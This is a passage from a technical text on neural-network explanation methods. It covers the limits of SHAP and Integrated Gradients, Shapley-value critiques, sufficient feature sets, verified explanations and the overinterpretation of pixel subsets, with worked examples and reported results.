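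AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. It replaces the softmax that produces the attention weights with a linear approximation at the current input, and it passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged. The AttnLRP paper reports that the method was more faithful than earlier ones on several transformers, including Llama 2, and took little more computation than a single backward pass. Shapley values justify the equal split, because they also divide a product in half if an absent factor counts as 0. This justification depends on that choice of baseline, just as the other contributions depend on theirs.

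### Contribution and nearby change

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Similarly, a bank customer might read a positive contribution for income as a sign that a higher income would improve the score.

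A network with a single input shows why this can go wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x = 1, and compare two functions:

- f(t) = t, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, after which it falls with slope −1 and reaches 1 at t = 1.

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, any complete method assigns it the whole difference, a contribution of 1, in both cases. But at x = 1 a small increase in the input raises f and lowers g, so we cannot tell from the contribution which way the score would move.

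A ReLU network needs only two units to compute g for inputs above 0. Two functions can also behave identically near an input but have different contributions. For example, the function max(0.5, t) behaves exactly like f near x = 1, but its contribution is 0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this example into a theorem. They define counterfactual behaviour as the scores a model gives as feature j varies within a distance δ of xj. A user has two hypotheses about this behaviour, for instance that the score rises with the feature (g0) or that it falls (g1). The user sees only the attributions and applies a test that gives a probability of rejecting g0.

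The test's specificity is the lowest probability of keeping g0 among all models that behave like g0 near x. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting g0 among all models that behave like g1. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" to mean a test that ignores the attributions and rejects g0 with a fixed probability p. Such a test has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1.

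The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), the contribution of xj is the one it would receive for fj alone. SHAP with marginal draws and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- Feature j can take values on both sides of the interval around xj, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to nearby values outside the interval.
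- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g0 or g1 inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it.

The first holds if, say, a single training example lies outside the interval and the baseline is the training data. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second whenever g0 and g1 are themselves piecewise linear. Under these assumptions, for every test based on the attributions,

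specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No such test can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

The proof constructs two models that a user cannot distinguish by their attributions. The first equals g0 inside the interval and follows straight lines outside it. The slopes of these lines do not affect the model's behaviour near x, but they do change its average score at the baseline. Because the method is complete and linear, the contribution of xj is g0(xj) minus that average, so a suitable slope can produce any contribution, including 0. The same construction with g1 produces a second model with the same attributions. Any test using only the attributions must therefore reject g0 with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

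Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means determining whether to raise or lower a feature to get a higher score. The other is detecting spurious features, which means determining whether the score depends on a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In both cases the worst-case guarantee is no better than random guessing.

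The theorem shows that attribution methods with the properties of completeness and linearity cannot guarantee correct conclusions about nearby inputs. Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

A worst-case result might depend on contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed the simple family f(t) = at^n − t, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain baselines, the contribution and the slope at t = 1 have opposite signs with a probability between 25% and 50%. For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The contribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which has a probability of about 31%.

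### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to see whether ordinary training avoids the problem. On four of the five tables, average test accuracy was 100% for the origin of wines, 80% for credit approval, 99% for chess outcomes and 85% for proteins in E. coli. On the fifth, the networks predicted the age of abalone with a mean squared error of 4.5. On the three image datasets, average test accuracy was 99% for handwritten digits, 90% for clothing and 80% for everyday objects.

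The experiment used 20 test examples per network and computed attributions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. The correct answers came from 20 copies of each example, with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the correct answer was whether the average score was higher when the feature increased or decreased. For spurious features, it was whether the score varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. The experiment then tested 40 thresholds for turning an attribution into an answer.

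SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where the features were single pixels, all the methods performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues present these results as curves of true positives against false positives, without summary statistics, and report similar results for changes from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

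The recourse results are less damaging to SHAP than they look. For a linear score, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit of income, and a customer's income is one unit below average. Income then contributes −2, even though a higher income would raise the score. The experiment used a rule that predicted an increase whenever the contribution exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below average. That rule could do badly even on a linear model, where dividing the contribution by the difference from the average would recover the weight exactly.

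This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the contribution has the same sign as the weight. Bilodeau and colleagues took the test from published practice, so the experiment reflects how some people use attributions, but it does not show that the attributions contained no useful information. The theorem does not have this weakness because it covers every possible test.

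### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case over a very rich class of models. It shows that some networks would mislead the user, not that a network trained on real data probably will. If the user knew that the network was linear, or that its slopes changed little between the baseline and the input, the contributions could be a good guide to nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that more structure would help. But a user who relies on such structure has to establish it separately, since it cannot be inferred from the attributions.

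A more basic reply is that contribution and local change are different quantities. In the example with one input, the contribution of 1 is correct for both functions because both scores are 1 higher than at the baseline. The mistake is using this figure to predict how the score will respond to a further change in the input. On this view, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are valid measures of contribution but unsuitable for many of the uses that make them popular, including advising a bank customer.

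The gradient measures the effect of small changes more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it can perfectly distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the interval around x is small enough. However, in their proof they choose the interval separately for each network. No single width works for every ReLU network, because the slope can change arbitrarily close to x.

For larger changes, a user can query the network directly. In the example with one input, running the network at t = 0.9 and t = 1.1 immediately distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for detecting spurious features when the slope never exceeds a known limit L. If the score reaches ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and would be 0 throughout if the feature were irrelevant, it must also be above 0 at neighbouring points. Random queries will eventually find one. With n queries, they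 calculate the probability of success as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

The number of queries this approach needs grows quickly with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, a slope limit of 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, an estimated 20,000 queries would detect the change with over 90% probability. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the change is largest well inside the range. A score that rises with every feature is highest at a corner, where the region to be found could be about a thousand times smaller.

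### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values by comparing them with sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features' values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take, and a sufficient set is minimal if it has no unnecessary members. They call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

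In a simple example with three binary inputs, the output equals x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values of x1 and x2 form the only minimal set that guarantees this output, so x3 is irrelevant. With uniformly random baseline values, however, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8, so x3 receives a nonzero contribution even though changing it alone would not change the output.

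At (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. All three features are relevant, but the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Adding x1 raises the average score by 1/4 when only x2 is present and lowers it by 1/4 when only x3 is present, so the effects cancel. Ignoring x1 happens to be safe here because x2 and x3 are enough to guarantee the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four binary inputs. The percentages count functions for which the problem occurs at one or more of the 16 possible inputs:

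| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 | 11.90% |
| At the same input, a relevant feature has 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These figures make the problems look more common than they would be for a typical output. The second problem affects most functions, but Huang and Marques-Silva found it in only about one in ten pairs of a function and an input (105,184 of 1,048,576). In their small decision trees trained on real datasets, the share of inputs with an irrelevant feature ranked too high ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. The problem also occurs in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that misleading cases exist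 for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, depending on the problem.

In one of their four-input functions, an irrelevant feature, x1, has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. The output is always 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 0 if exactly one of the other inputs differs from (0, 0, 1), and 1 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 1), the last three inputs guarantee an output of 1 whatever x1 is. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of −0.172, while the others have 0.120 each.

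This figure is defensible because the value of x1 does make an output of 1 less likely when nothing else is known. The average output over all 16 inputs is 0.8125, and it falls to 0.625 once x1 is known to be 0. The value of x1 becomes irrelevant only when the other three values are held fixed, which is an instance of conditional irrelevance. Shapley values include the effect of x1 both before and after the others are known. They therefore accurately measure contributions to the difference from the average, but they can mislead someone who uses them to decide which features to ignore.

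In later work, the critics attribute the problems entirely to the value function v, which averages the score over the absent features, rather than to Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) makes this argument and proposes replacing v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement inspired by the games Shapley and Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power.

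In such a game, a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The natural equivalent sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example with three inputs at (1, 0, 1), x1 and x2 then get 1/2 each and x3 gets 0. At (1, 1, 1), they get 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so every relevant feature receives some credit. The axioms still hold in both cases, but the contributions are now shares of responsibility for guaranteeing the output instead of shares of the difference from an average score.

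However, such values can be hard to compute. In their original paper, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that an efficient method was unlikely to exist for one broad class of Boolean circuits, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already hard for that class. Létoffé and colleagues identify some kinds of classifier for which their new scores are tractable, and they offer a change to the SHAP software that removes some of the known faults with little extra computation. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still present the standard use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

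## Relevance as sufficiency

Huang and Marques-Silva judged Shapley values against sets of features that guarantee the output. Such a set can also serve as the explanation. The explainer names a few features, rather than scoring every one, and claims that the rest cannot change the output as long as those few keep their values. Heatmaps also imply that some features are irrelevant, but this version of the claim is precise enough to prove or refute.

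### Sufficient sets and necessary features

In symbols, a set S of features of the input x is sufficient if

f(y) = f(x) for every y with y_S = x_S

The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Explainers therefore look for minimal sets.

A feature is necessary if changing it while holding all the others at their actual values can change the output. The necessary features are exactly those that belong to every sufficient set. A set that omits a necessary feature is not sufficient, because changing that feature alone can change the output. If a feature is not necessary, the set of all the other features is sufficient, so the feature does not belong to every sufficient set.

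The example network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows how far the two notions can come apart when its inputs are 0 or 1:

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | {x1} and {x2} | none |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | {x1} | x1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | {x1, x2} | x1 and x2 |

At (1, 1, 0), either x1 or x2 alone is enough to fix the output, so neither is necessary, and removing one feature at a time identifies no relevant features. The explanation is also not unique, since {x1} and {x2} are both sufficient. Reporting only {x1} correctly implies that x2 can be ignored given x1 = 1, but it would be wrong to conclude that x2 could never have mattered.

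Listing every minimal set would prevent that mistake, but there can be far too many. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among 21 binary inputs, all set to 1. Any eleven of them guarantee the result, so there are 352,716 minimal sets.

### Cells of one shape

A set S of features also defines a cell, the set of all inputs that agree with x on S. S is sufficient exactly when the output is the same throughout this cell, so choosing a sufficient set is a form of coarse-graining. Fixing fewer features gives a larger cell, so calling a smaller set sufficient is a stronger claim that the remaining features are irrelevant.

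But each of these cells must be a slice of the input space, with some components fixed and the others varying freely. For the output at (1, 1, 0), the largest exact cell contains the six inputs for which "x1 or x2" holds, and no slice matches it. The largest slices inside it are x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, with four inputs each. Together they cover all six inputs, so the complete list of minimal sets can express "at least one of x1 and x2", which a heatmap cannot do.

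The restriction is more serious for photographs. The cell "photographs with snow at the bottom" contains many patterns of pixels, while a slice fixes the exact brightness of particular pixels. A sufficient set of snowy pixels therefore shows that this snow, in this position, was enough to produce the answer, but not that other snow would have been.

### Sufficient with high probability

Demanding the same output for every possible filling is strict, and a classifier may fail the test because of one bizarre image. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a weaker condition for functions with binary inputs and outputs. A set S is δ-relevant if

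P(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ

when each component outside S is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. With δ = 1, this is sufficiency.

At (1, 1, 0), {x1} and {x2} are both 1-relevant. If nothing is fixed, the output is 1 for three of the four settings of x1 and x2, so the empty set is already 3/4-relevant. An explainer who chose δ = 0.75 and looked for the smallest set would report that no feature was needed. That answer is correct, because the network outputs 1 for most inputs, but it does not explain much. A useful δ has to be higher than the probability of getting the same output from a completely random input.

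A high δ is an average-case claim, so it also allows exceptions that sufficiency, a worst-case claim, rules out. If 20 binary components are free and only one of their 1,048,576 settings changes the output, the fixed set is more than 0.999999-relevant but not sufficient. A δ-relevant set can also stop being δ-relevant when features are added. At (0, 1, 0), for example, fixing x1 lowers the probability that the output is 1 from 3/4 to 1/2.

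The result also depends on the distribution used to fill in the removed features, as it does for every removal-based method. If the values are drawn conditional on the kept features, {x3} counts as sufficient at (1, 1, 1) when x1 and x3 are always equal in the data, even though the network ignores x3.

### Rate-distortion explanations

For scores that vary continuously, we need to measure how much the output changes as well as how often. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure from the theory of data compression, in which a shorter description (a lower rate) means a larger error (more distortion). Here the description is the set of components the explainer keeps.

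They first define the obfuscation of x, a random input y that equals x on S and takes its other components from a chosen noise distribution. The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the score:

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

The rate function gives the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}

If the output is binary, the squared change is 1 when the output changes and 0 otherwise, so D(S) is half the probability of a change. S is therefore δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. At (1, 1, 0) with uniform binary noise, the empty set has distortion ½ × ¼ = 1/8, and {x1} and {x2} each have distortion 0. The rate function is thus 0 for ε of 1/8 or more and 1 for any smaller ε.

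A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 2^784 possible sets, so nobody can try them all. Macdonald and colleagues replace the set with a mask s that gives each component a weight between 0 and 1. The obfuscated input becomes a blend of the original and the noise n:

yi = si xi + (1 − si) ni

Their method, RDE, uses gradient descent to minimise D(s) + λ Σ si, where λ controls the penalty for keeping more of the input.

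In the example network, the blend can lower the score at (1, 1, 0) only when the noise is 0 in both x1 and x2, which happens a quarter of the time. The score is then s1 + s2, up to a maximum of 1. As long as s1 + s2 is below 1, the distortion is

D(s) = ⅛ (1 − s1 − s2)²

For λ below 1/4, the minimum lies at s1 + s2 = 1 − 4λ and s3 = 0. With λ = 0.05, the first two weights must add up to 0.8, but the objective does not determine how to divide that total between them. Gradient descent from equal weights treats x1 and x2 alike, so it ends at 0.4 for each. For λ of 1/4 or more, the best mask is empty.

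The relaxation changes what the explanation means. A mask of (0.4, 0.4, 0) correctly separates x1 and x2 from x3, but it no longer shows that either input would be enough alone. The mask (½, ½, 0) has zero distortion and the same total weight as {x1}, because two half-strength inputs add up to 1 in this network, yet a reader could easily take it to mean that both inputs were needed.

The distortion is also hard to compute, since it is an average over all possible values of the noise. Macdonald and colleagues approximate it by treating the values in each layer as normally distributed and computing their means and variances from those of the previous layer. One version assumes that the values within a layer are uncorrelated, while another approximates their correlations.

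They compared RDE with seven other methods, including SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation, on two image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99% accuracy, and the other classified colour photographs from the ten-class STL-10 collection with 93.5% accuracy. Their test starts with pure noise, restores the original pixels from the most to the least relevant, and records the distortion along the way. They averaged the distortion over 50 images from each collection, using 512 noise samples per digit and 64 per photograph.

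For digits, distortion fell fastest with RDE as pixels were restored. For one image of a 6, its map marked an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. For photographs, RDE also did best when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better at some later stages. Macdonald and colleagues expected this pattern because RDE looks for small sets. The comparison favours RDE because it scores methods on almost the same quantity that RDE minimises. The results show that the approximate search works, which was not obvious, but not that relevance should be defined as low distortion.

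### Why finding the smallest set is hard

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k components exists is NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. This means the problem is among the hardest in the class NP^PP.

The NP in NP^PP comes from searching the candidate sets, whose number grows exponentially with the number of components. The PP comes from checking a single candidate, which requires finding what share of all fillings preserve the output. Researchers believe that NP^PP problems are considerably harder than those in either class alone. Checking is somewhat easier for fully sufficient sets, because a single filling that changes the output rules out a candidate. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) places the search for the smallest such set, with binary inputs, in a lower class called Σ2P,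 which here means guessing a set and then checking whether any filling changes the output.

The proof of hardness starts from a known NP^PP-complete problem, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. An explainer can only choose which variables to fix, because the input already determines their values. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore duplicate each of the k variables and construct an input in which one copy is 0 and the other is 1. Fixing the first copy amounts to choosing 0, and fixing the second amounts to choosing 1. When the two copies disagree, an added term makes the result true with probability one half, so these cases do not affect whether the majority is true or false. Further steps change the threshold from one half to δ and allow the explainer to choose from all the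 variables.

In practice, the exact probability rarely matters. If we accept any answer for sets whose probability lies between δ − γ and δ, we can check a candidate set by random sampling. With γ = 0.1, a test using 220 random fillings is correct at least two thirds of the time, and we can make errors as rare as we like by repeating it.

But finding a good candidate is still hard. Marking every component gives a set at most d times as large as necessary, where d is the number of components. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, even with the gap γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor, such as d^0.99, unless P = NP.

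The argument constructs a function that outputs 1 if a given formula is true or if every member of a long list of extra inputs is 1. To explain the output when all inputs are 1, fixing a fairly small set of inputs is enough if some setting of the formula's variables makes it true. Otherwise, only the extra inputs can secure the output, and the explainer must fix nearly all of them. A method that reliably distinguished the two cases could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any setting makes a formula true.

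ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions, so the result applies to networks as a class. But these networks were not trained on real data such as photographs, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis concerns the worst case. Many problems that are hard in this sense are routinely solved in practice. The theorem does not establish whether small sets are easy to find in ordinary trained networks. It does rule out a general guarantee that a fast method will find a small set when one exists. When such a method returns a large set, we therefore cannot usually tell whether the network relied on many features or the search missed a smaller set.

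### Anchors, sufficient input subsets and verified reasons

Several methods search for sufficient sets without trying to find the smallest. They differ mainly in which fillings the set must withstand:

| Method | How it fills the other features | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | random draws | the output probably stays the same in a large share of cases |
| Sufficient input subsets | one fixed value, such as the mean | the score stays above a threshold for that filling |
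| Verified sufficient reasons | every value in a stated range | the output always stays the same |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "if the message contains these two words, the classifier answers 'atheism'". The method samples inputs that satisfy a rule's condition and estimates how often the classifier gives the same answer. Among rules for which this estimate passes a chosen threshold, the method favors those that apply to more inputs. An anchor is thus close to a δ-relevant set, with a sampled estimate in place of the exact probability.

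The sufficient input subsets method uses a much weaker standard, because it tests only one filling of the inputs outside the subset. Filling every input of the example network with the mean of 0.5 leaves the score at 1, so by this standard the empty set is sufficient at (1, 1, 0).

Verified sufficient reasons require a proof. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual procedure:

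1. Start with all the features in the set.
2. Pick one and ask a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, whether the set is still sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat for every other feature.

The result is minimal but depends on the order of testing. At (1, 1, 0), testing x1 first leads to {x2}, and testing x2 first leads to {x1}. A different order might also have found a much smaller set.

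A verifier can bound the score by following ranges of values through the network. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a small network receives (0, 1, 1) and scores 15 for the first class and 46 for the second. With the last two inputs fixed and the first free to vary from 0 to 1, the first class's score stays between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, which proves that the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

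For larger networks, Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by coarse-graining the network. They merge units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error this introduces, so any set sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse does not hold, so they gradually restore the merged units, which lets them drop more features from the set. They also found that most of the sets chosen by heuristic methods were not sufficient.

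### How large a network can be verified

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report some of the largest verified explanations so far. Their algorithm, FaVeX, reuses work from one proof to the next and looks for counterexamples near earlier ones. The table shows averages for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 to 1:

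| ReLU units | Largest change to each free pixel | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The first two rows average over 100 images, the third over ten and the last over only three. The unit counts for the two larger networks are for colour images and are somewhat lower for digits. For the largest network, on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the computation took 109 minutes per image and the set contained 733 pixels.

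An explanation that marks 457 of 784 pixels as relevant leaves little to ignore, but it is this large partly because the verifier runs out of time. The standard procedure has to keep any pixel it cannot prove irrelevant. For the largest network, it took about four hours per digit and kept 452 pixels without finding a counterexample for any of them.

De Palma and colleagues therefore mark these pixels as unknown and let them vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, 249 are unknown. Each of the other 208 led to a counterexample when the verifier freed it together with the pixels already free. They consider these 208 pixels more important and show an example in which such pixels trace a recognisable change from one digit into another.

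That ranking is less secure than the proof of sufficiency. In their own example with nine medical measurements, the standard procedure proved that the eighth could vary safely. The new procedure had also let an unknown measurement vary, so it placed the eighth in the more important group. Whether a feature leads to a counterexample thus depends on which other features are already free to vary.

All these proofs also cover only small changes. Within a limit of 0.25, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white. At (1, 1, 0) in the example network, changes of up to 0.25 leave x1 + x2 at 1.5 or more, so the score stays at 1 even with no inputs fixed. The empty set is therefore a verified sufficient reason within that limit, although larger changes to x1 and x2 would lower the score. Because a pixel outside a verified set may still have mattered a great deal, a published set is hard to interpret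 without its limit.

The two larger networks had also been trained to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues tested only feedforward ReLU networks on images, and the largest, with 17 million parameters, is still small by current standards. The method cannot yet handle the networks that people most want explained, and the researchers expect that text would require substantial changes to it because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts.

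### Overinterpretation

Even a small set that passes its test can be baffling. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for sufficient input subsets in photographs from CIFAR-10, which measure 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn with the mean value, find the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least, and remove it. Continue until no pixels remain.
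2. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

For three standard convolutional networks, the subsets that secured 99% confidence contained on average less than 3% of the pixels. Carter and colleagues also kept the last 5% of pixels to be removed from every test image, about 51 pixels each. Accuracy barely changed, whereas a random 5% reduced it to chance:

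| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who looked at 100 such images named the right class only 19.2% of the time. They reached 40.0% when shown 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when shown half, compared with about 94% for people who see full images. Carter and colleagues say a network is overinterpreting when it finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that mean nothing to people.

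Carter and colleagues also found that the pixel subsets transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8%. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Yet when they trained networks from scratch on selected pixels alone, those networks classified the selected pixels of test images with 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the whole dataset, and that a network can learn many different patterns of this kind.

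If they are right, an implausible explanation may be faithful, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. But the subsets show only that these 51 pixels are enough to keep the network confident when every other pixel has the mean colour. The procedure searches a huge number of masked images for one that does this, and such images are unlike anything in training. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels are unaltered, but the other 95% are altered, and Jain and colleagues' work on missingness bias shows that masking can itself change a network's output. The result therefore does not establish that the network relied on these pixels when it classified the full photograph.

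### Could the choice of pixels reveal the answer?

The retraining result seems to meet this objection, since the new networks were trained on masked images. But a mask chosen separately for each image can leak the class. Here each mask kept the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, in the test images as well as the training images. A new network could learn to recover that prediction from the positions or colours of those pixels.

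As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network had predicted rather than the true class, so the masks contained no information about the true class when the prediction was wrong. But the prediction was right for more than nine in ten images, and for those images the pixels were still selected for the true class.

If the new networks recover the first network's prediction, their accuracy should match that of the network that chose the pixels, whatever their own design. Carter and colleagues' results for networks trained on another design's pixels largely fit this pattern:

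| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on them | New network | New network's accuracy on them | Same design on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | ResNet18 | 92.53% | 95.17% |
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | VGG16 | 92.47% | 93.69% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | ResNet20 | 94.88% | 92.52% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | VGG16 | 94.88% | 93.69% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet20 | 92.05% | 92.52% |
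| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet18 | 92.57% | 95.17% |

The most telling result is in the third row, where a ResNet20 does better with 5% of the pixels than with all of them, provided that a more accurate network chose the 5%. Leakage would also explain why the subsets are of little use to an existing network but very useful to one trained on them, since a network would have to learn what the choice of pixels encodes before it could use it.

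This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the selection may also help by removing distracting detail. A direct test would be to paint all the chosen pixels the same colour and train a network on their positions alone. High accuracy would show that the mask reveals the class, although low accuracy would not rule out leakage through colour.

Random masks cannot leak the class, so they give a cleaner estimate of how much evidence scattered pixels contain. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 was right 71.4% of the time after training on a selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% after training on a random 10%. When allowed five guesses, the network trained on random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. Random selection is therefore enough to show that scattered pixels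 carry a good deal of information that people cannot use.

Some of the ImageNet subsets look more like ordinary shortcuts. The pixels selected for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and table, and those for a panda included bamboo. Carter and colleagues also found that the selected pixels clustered along image borders, and took this as a sign that the network relied on backgrounds. However, they had used a faster, gradient-based version of the search, because the original would have needed about four billion runs of the network per image. On CIFAR-10, the faster version also favoured the edges, whereas the original search had produced a different pattern, so the clustering may come partly from the search.

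They found two partial remedies, judging each by whether it made the subsets larger. One was averaging the outputs of several networks. The other was hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, which lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points on ordinary images but raised it by five to six on images with blur, noise and other damage.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to newer models. A network trained to resist adversarial examples also had subsets that made no sense to people. For vision transformers, the evidence is a few illustrated subsets from one model, which look similar. Repeating the search with dropped patches, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, would help separate what the model relies on from how it reacts to the mask. However, masks chosen to suit each prediction could still leak the class to a retrained network.

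## The units of an explanation

The 51 pixels that kept Carter and colleagues' networks confident mean nothing to a person, partly because single pixels rarely do. An explainer can use features other than pixels. Every method starts from a list of units, the features it can keep, remove or score, and the choice of units limits what the explanation can express.

### What the choice of units rules out

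An input x can be written as x = g(h1, …, hk), where the h's are the values of the units and g rebuilds the input from them. Kolek and colleagues state their rate-distortion framework in this general form. If the units are pixels, g puts each pixel in its place. If they are the frequencies in a recording, g adds up the corresponding waves. A method can vary some units while holding others fixed, but it cannot separate the parts of a single unit.

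| Unit | What a method can vary | What a list of relevant units leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | the colour of one dot | edges, textures and shapes, except as sets of dots |
| Superpixel | a patch of similar neighbouring pixels | differences within the patch |
| Wavelet or shearlet coefficient | the strength of a pattern with a given place, size and direction | single dots and whole objects |
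| Token | a word or part of a word | phrases that work as a whole |
| Passage | a sentence or paragraph | which of its words mattered |
| Learned internal feature | a pattern of activity inside the network | activity that the learned features fail to reproduce |

Finer units do not always help. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of points in a plane. Its score is 1 in the upper right quarter and 0 elsewhere, and we want to explain the score at (0.5, 0.5). If we fix the horizontal coordinate and draw the vertical one at random between −1 and 1, the score stays at 1 only half the time, and fixing the vertical coordinate instead does no better. We can also describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre, which still takes two numbers and loses no information. Fixing the angle at 45 degrees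 then keeps the score at 1 at every distance above 0, so the angle alone is sufficient.

LIME and SHAP often divide photographs into patches of pixels, called superpixels, because scoring fifty patches is far easier than scoring 50,000 pixels. The program that draws the patches usually groups pixels by colour and position, without using the network. If a husky's white paw falls in the same patch as the snow around it, the explanation cannot show which of the two the classifier used. Grad-CAM's coarse grid of square cells has the same limitation.

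### CartoonX

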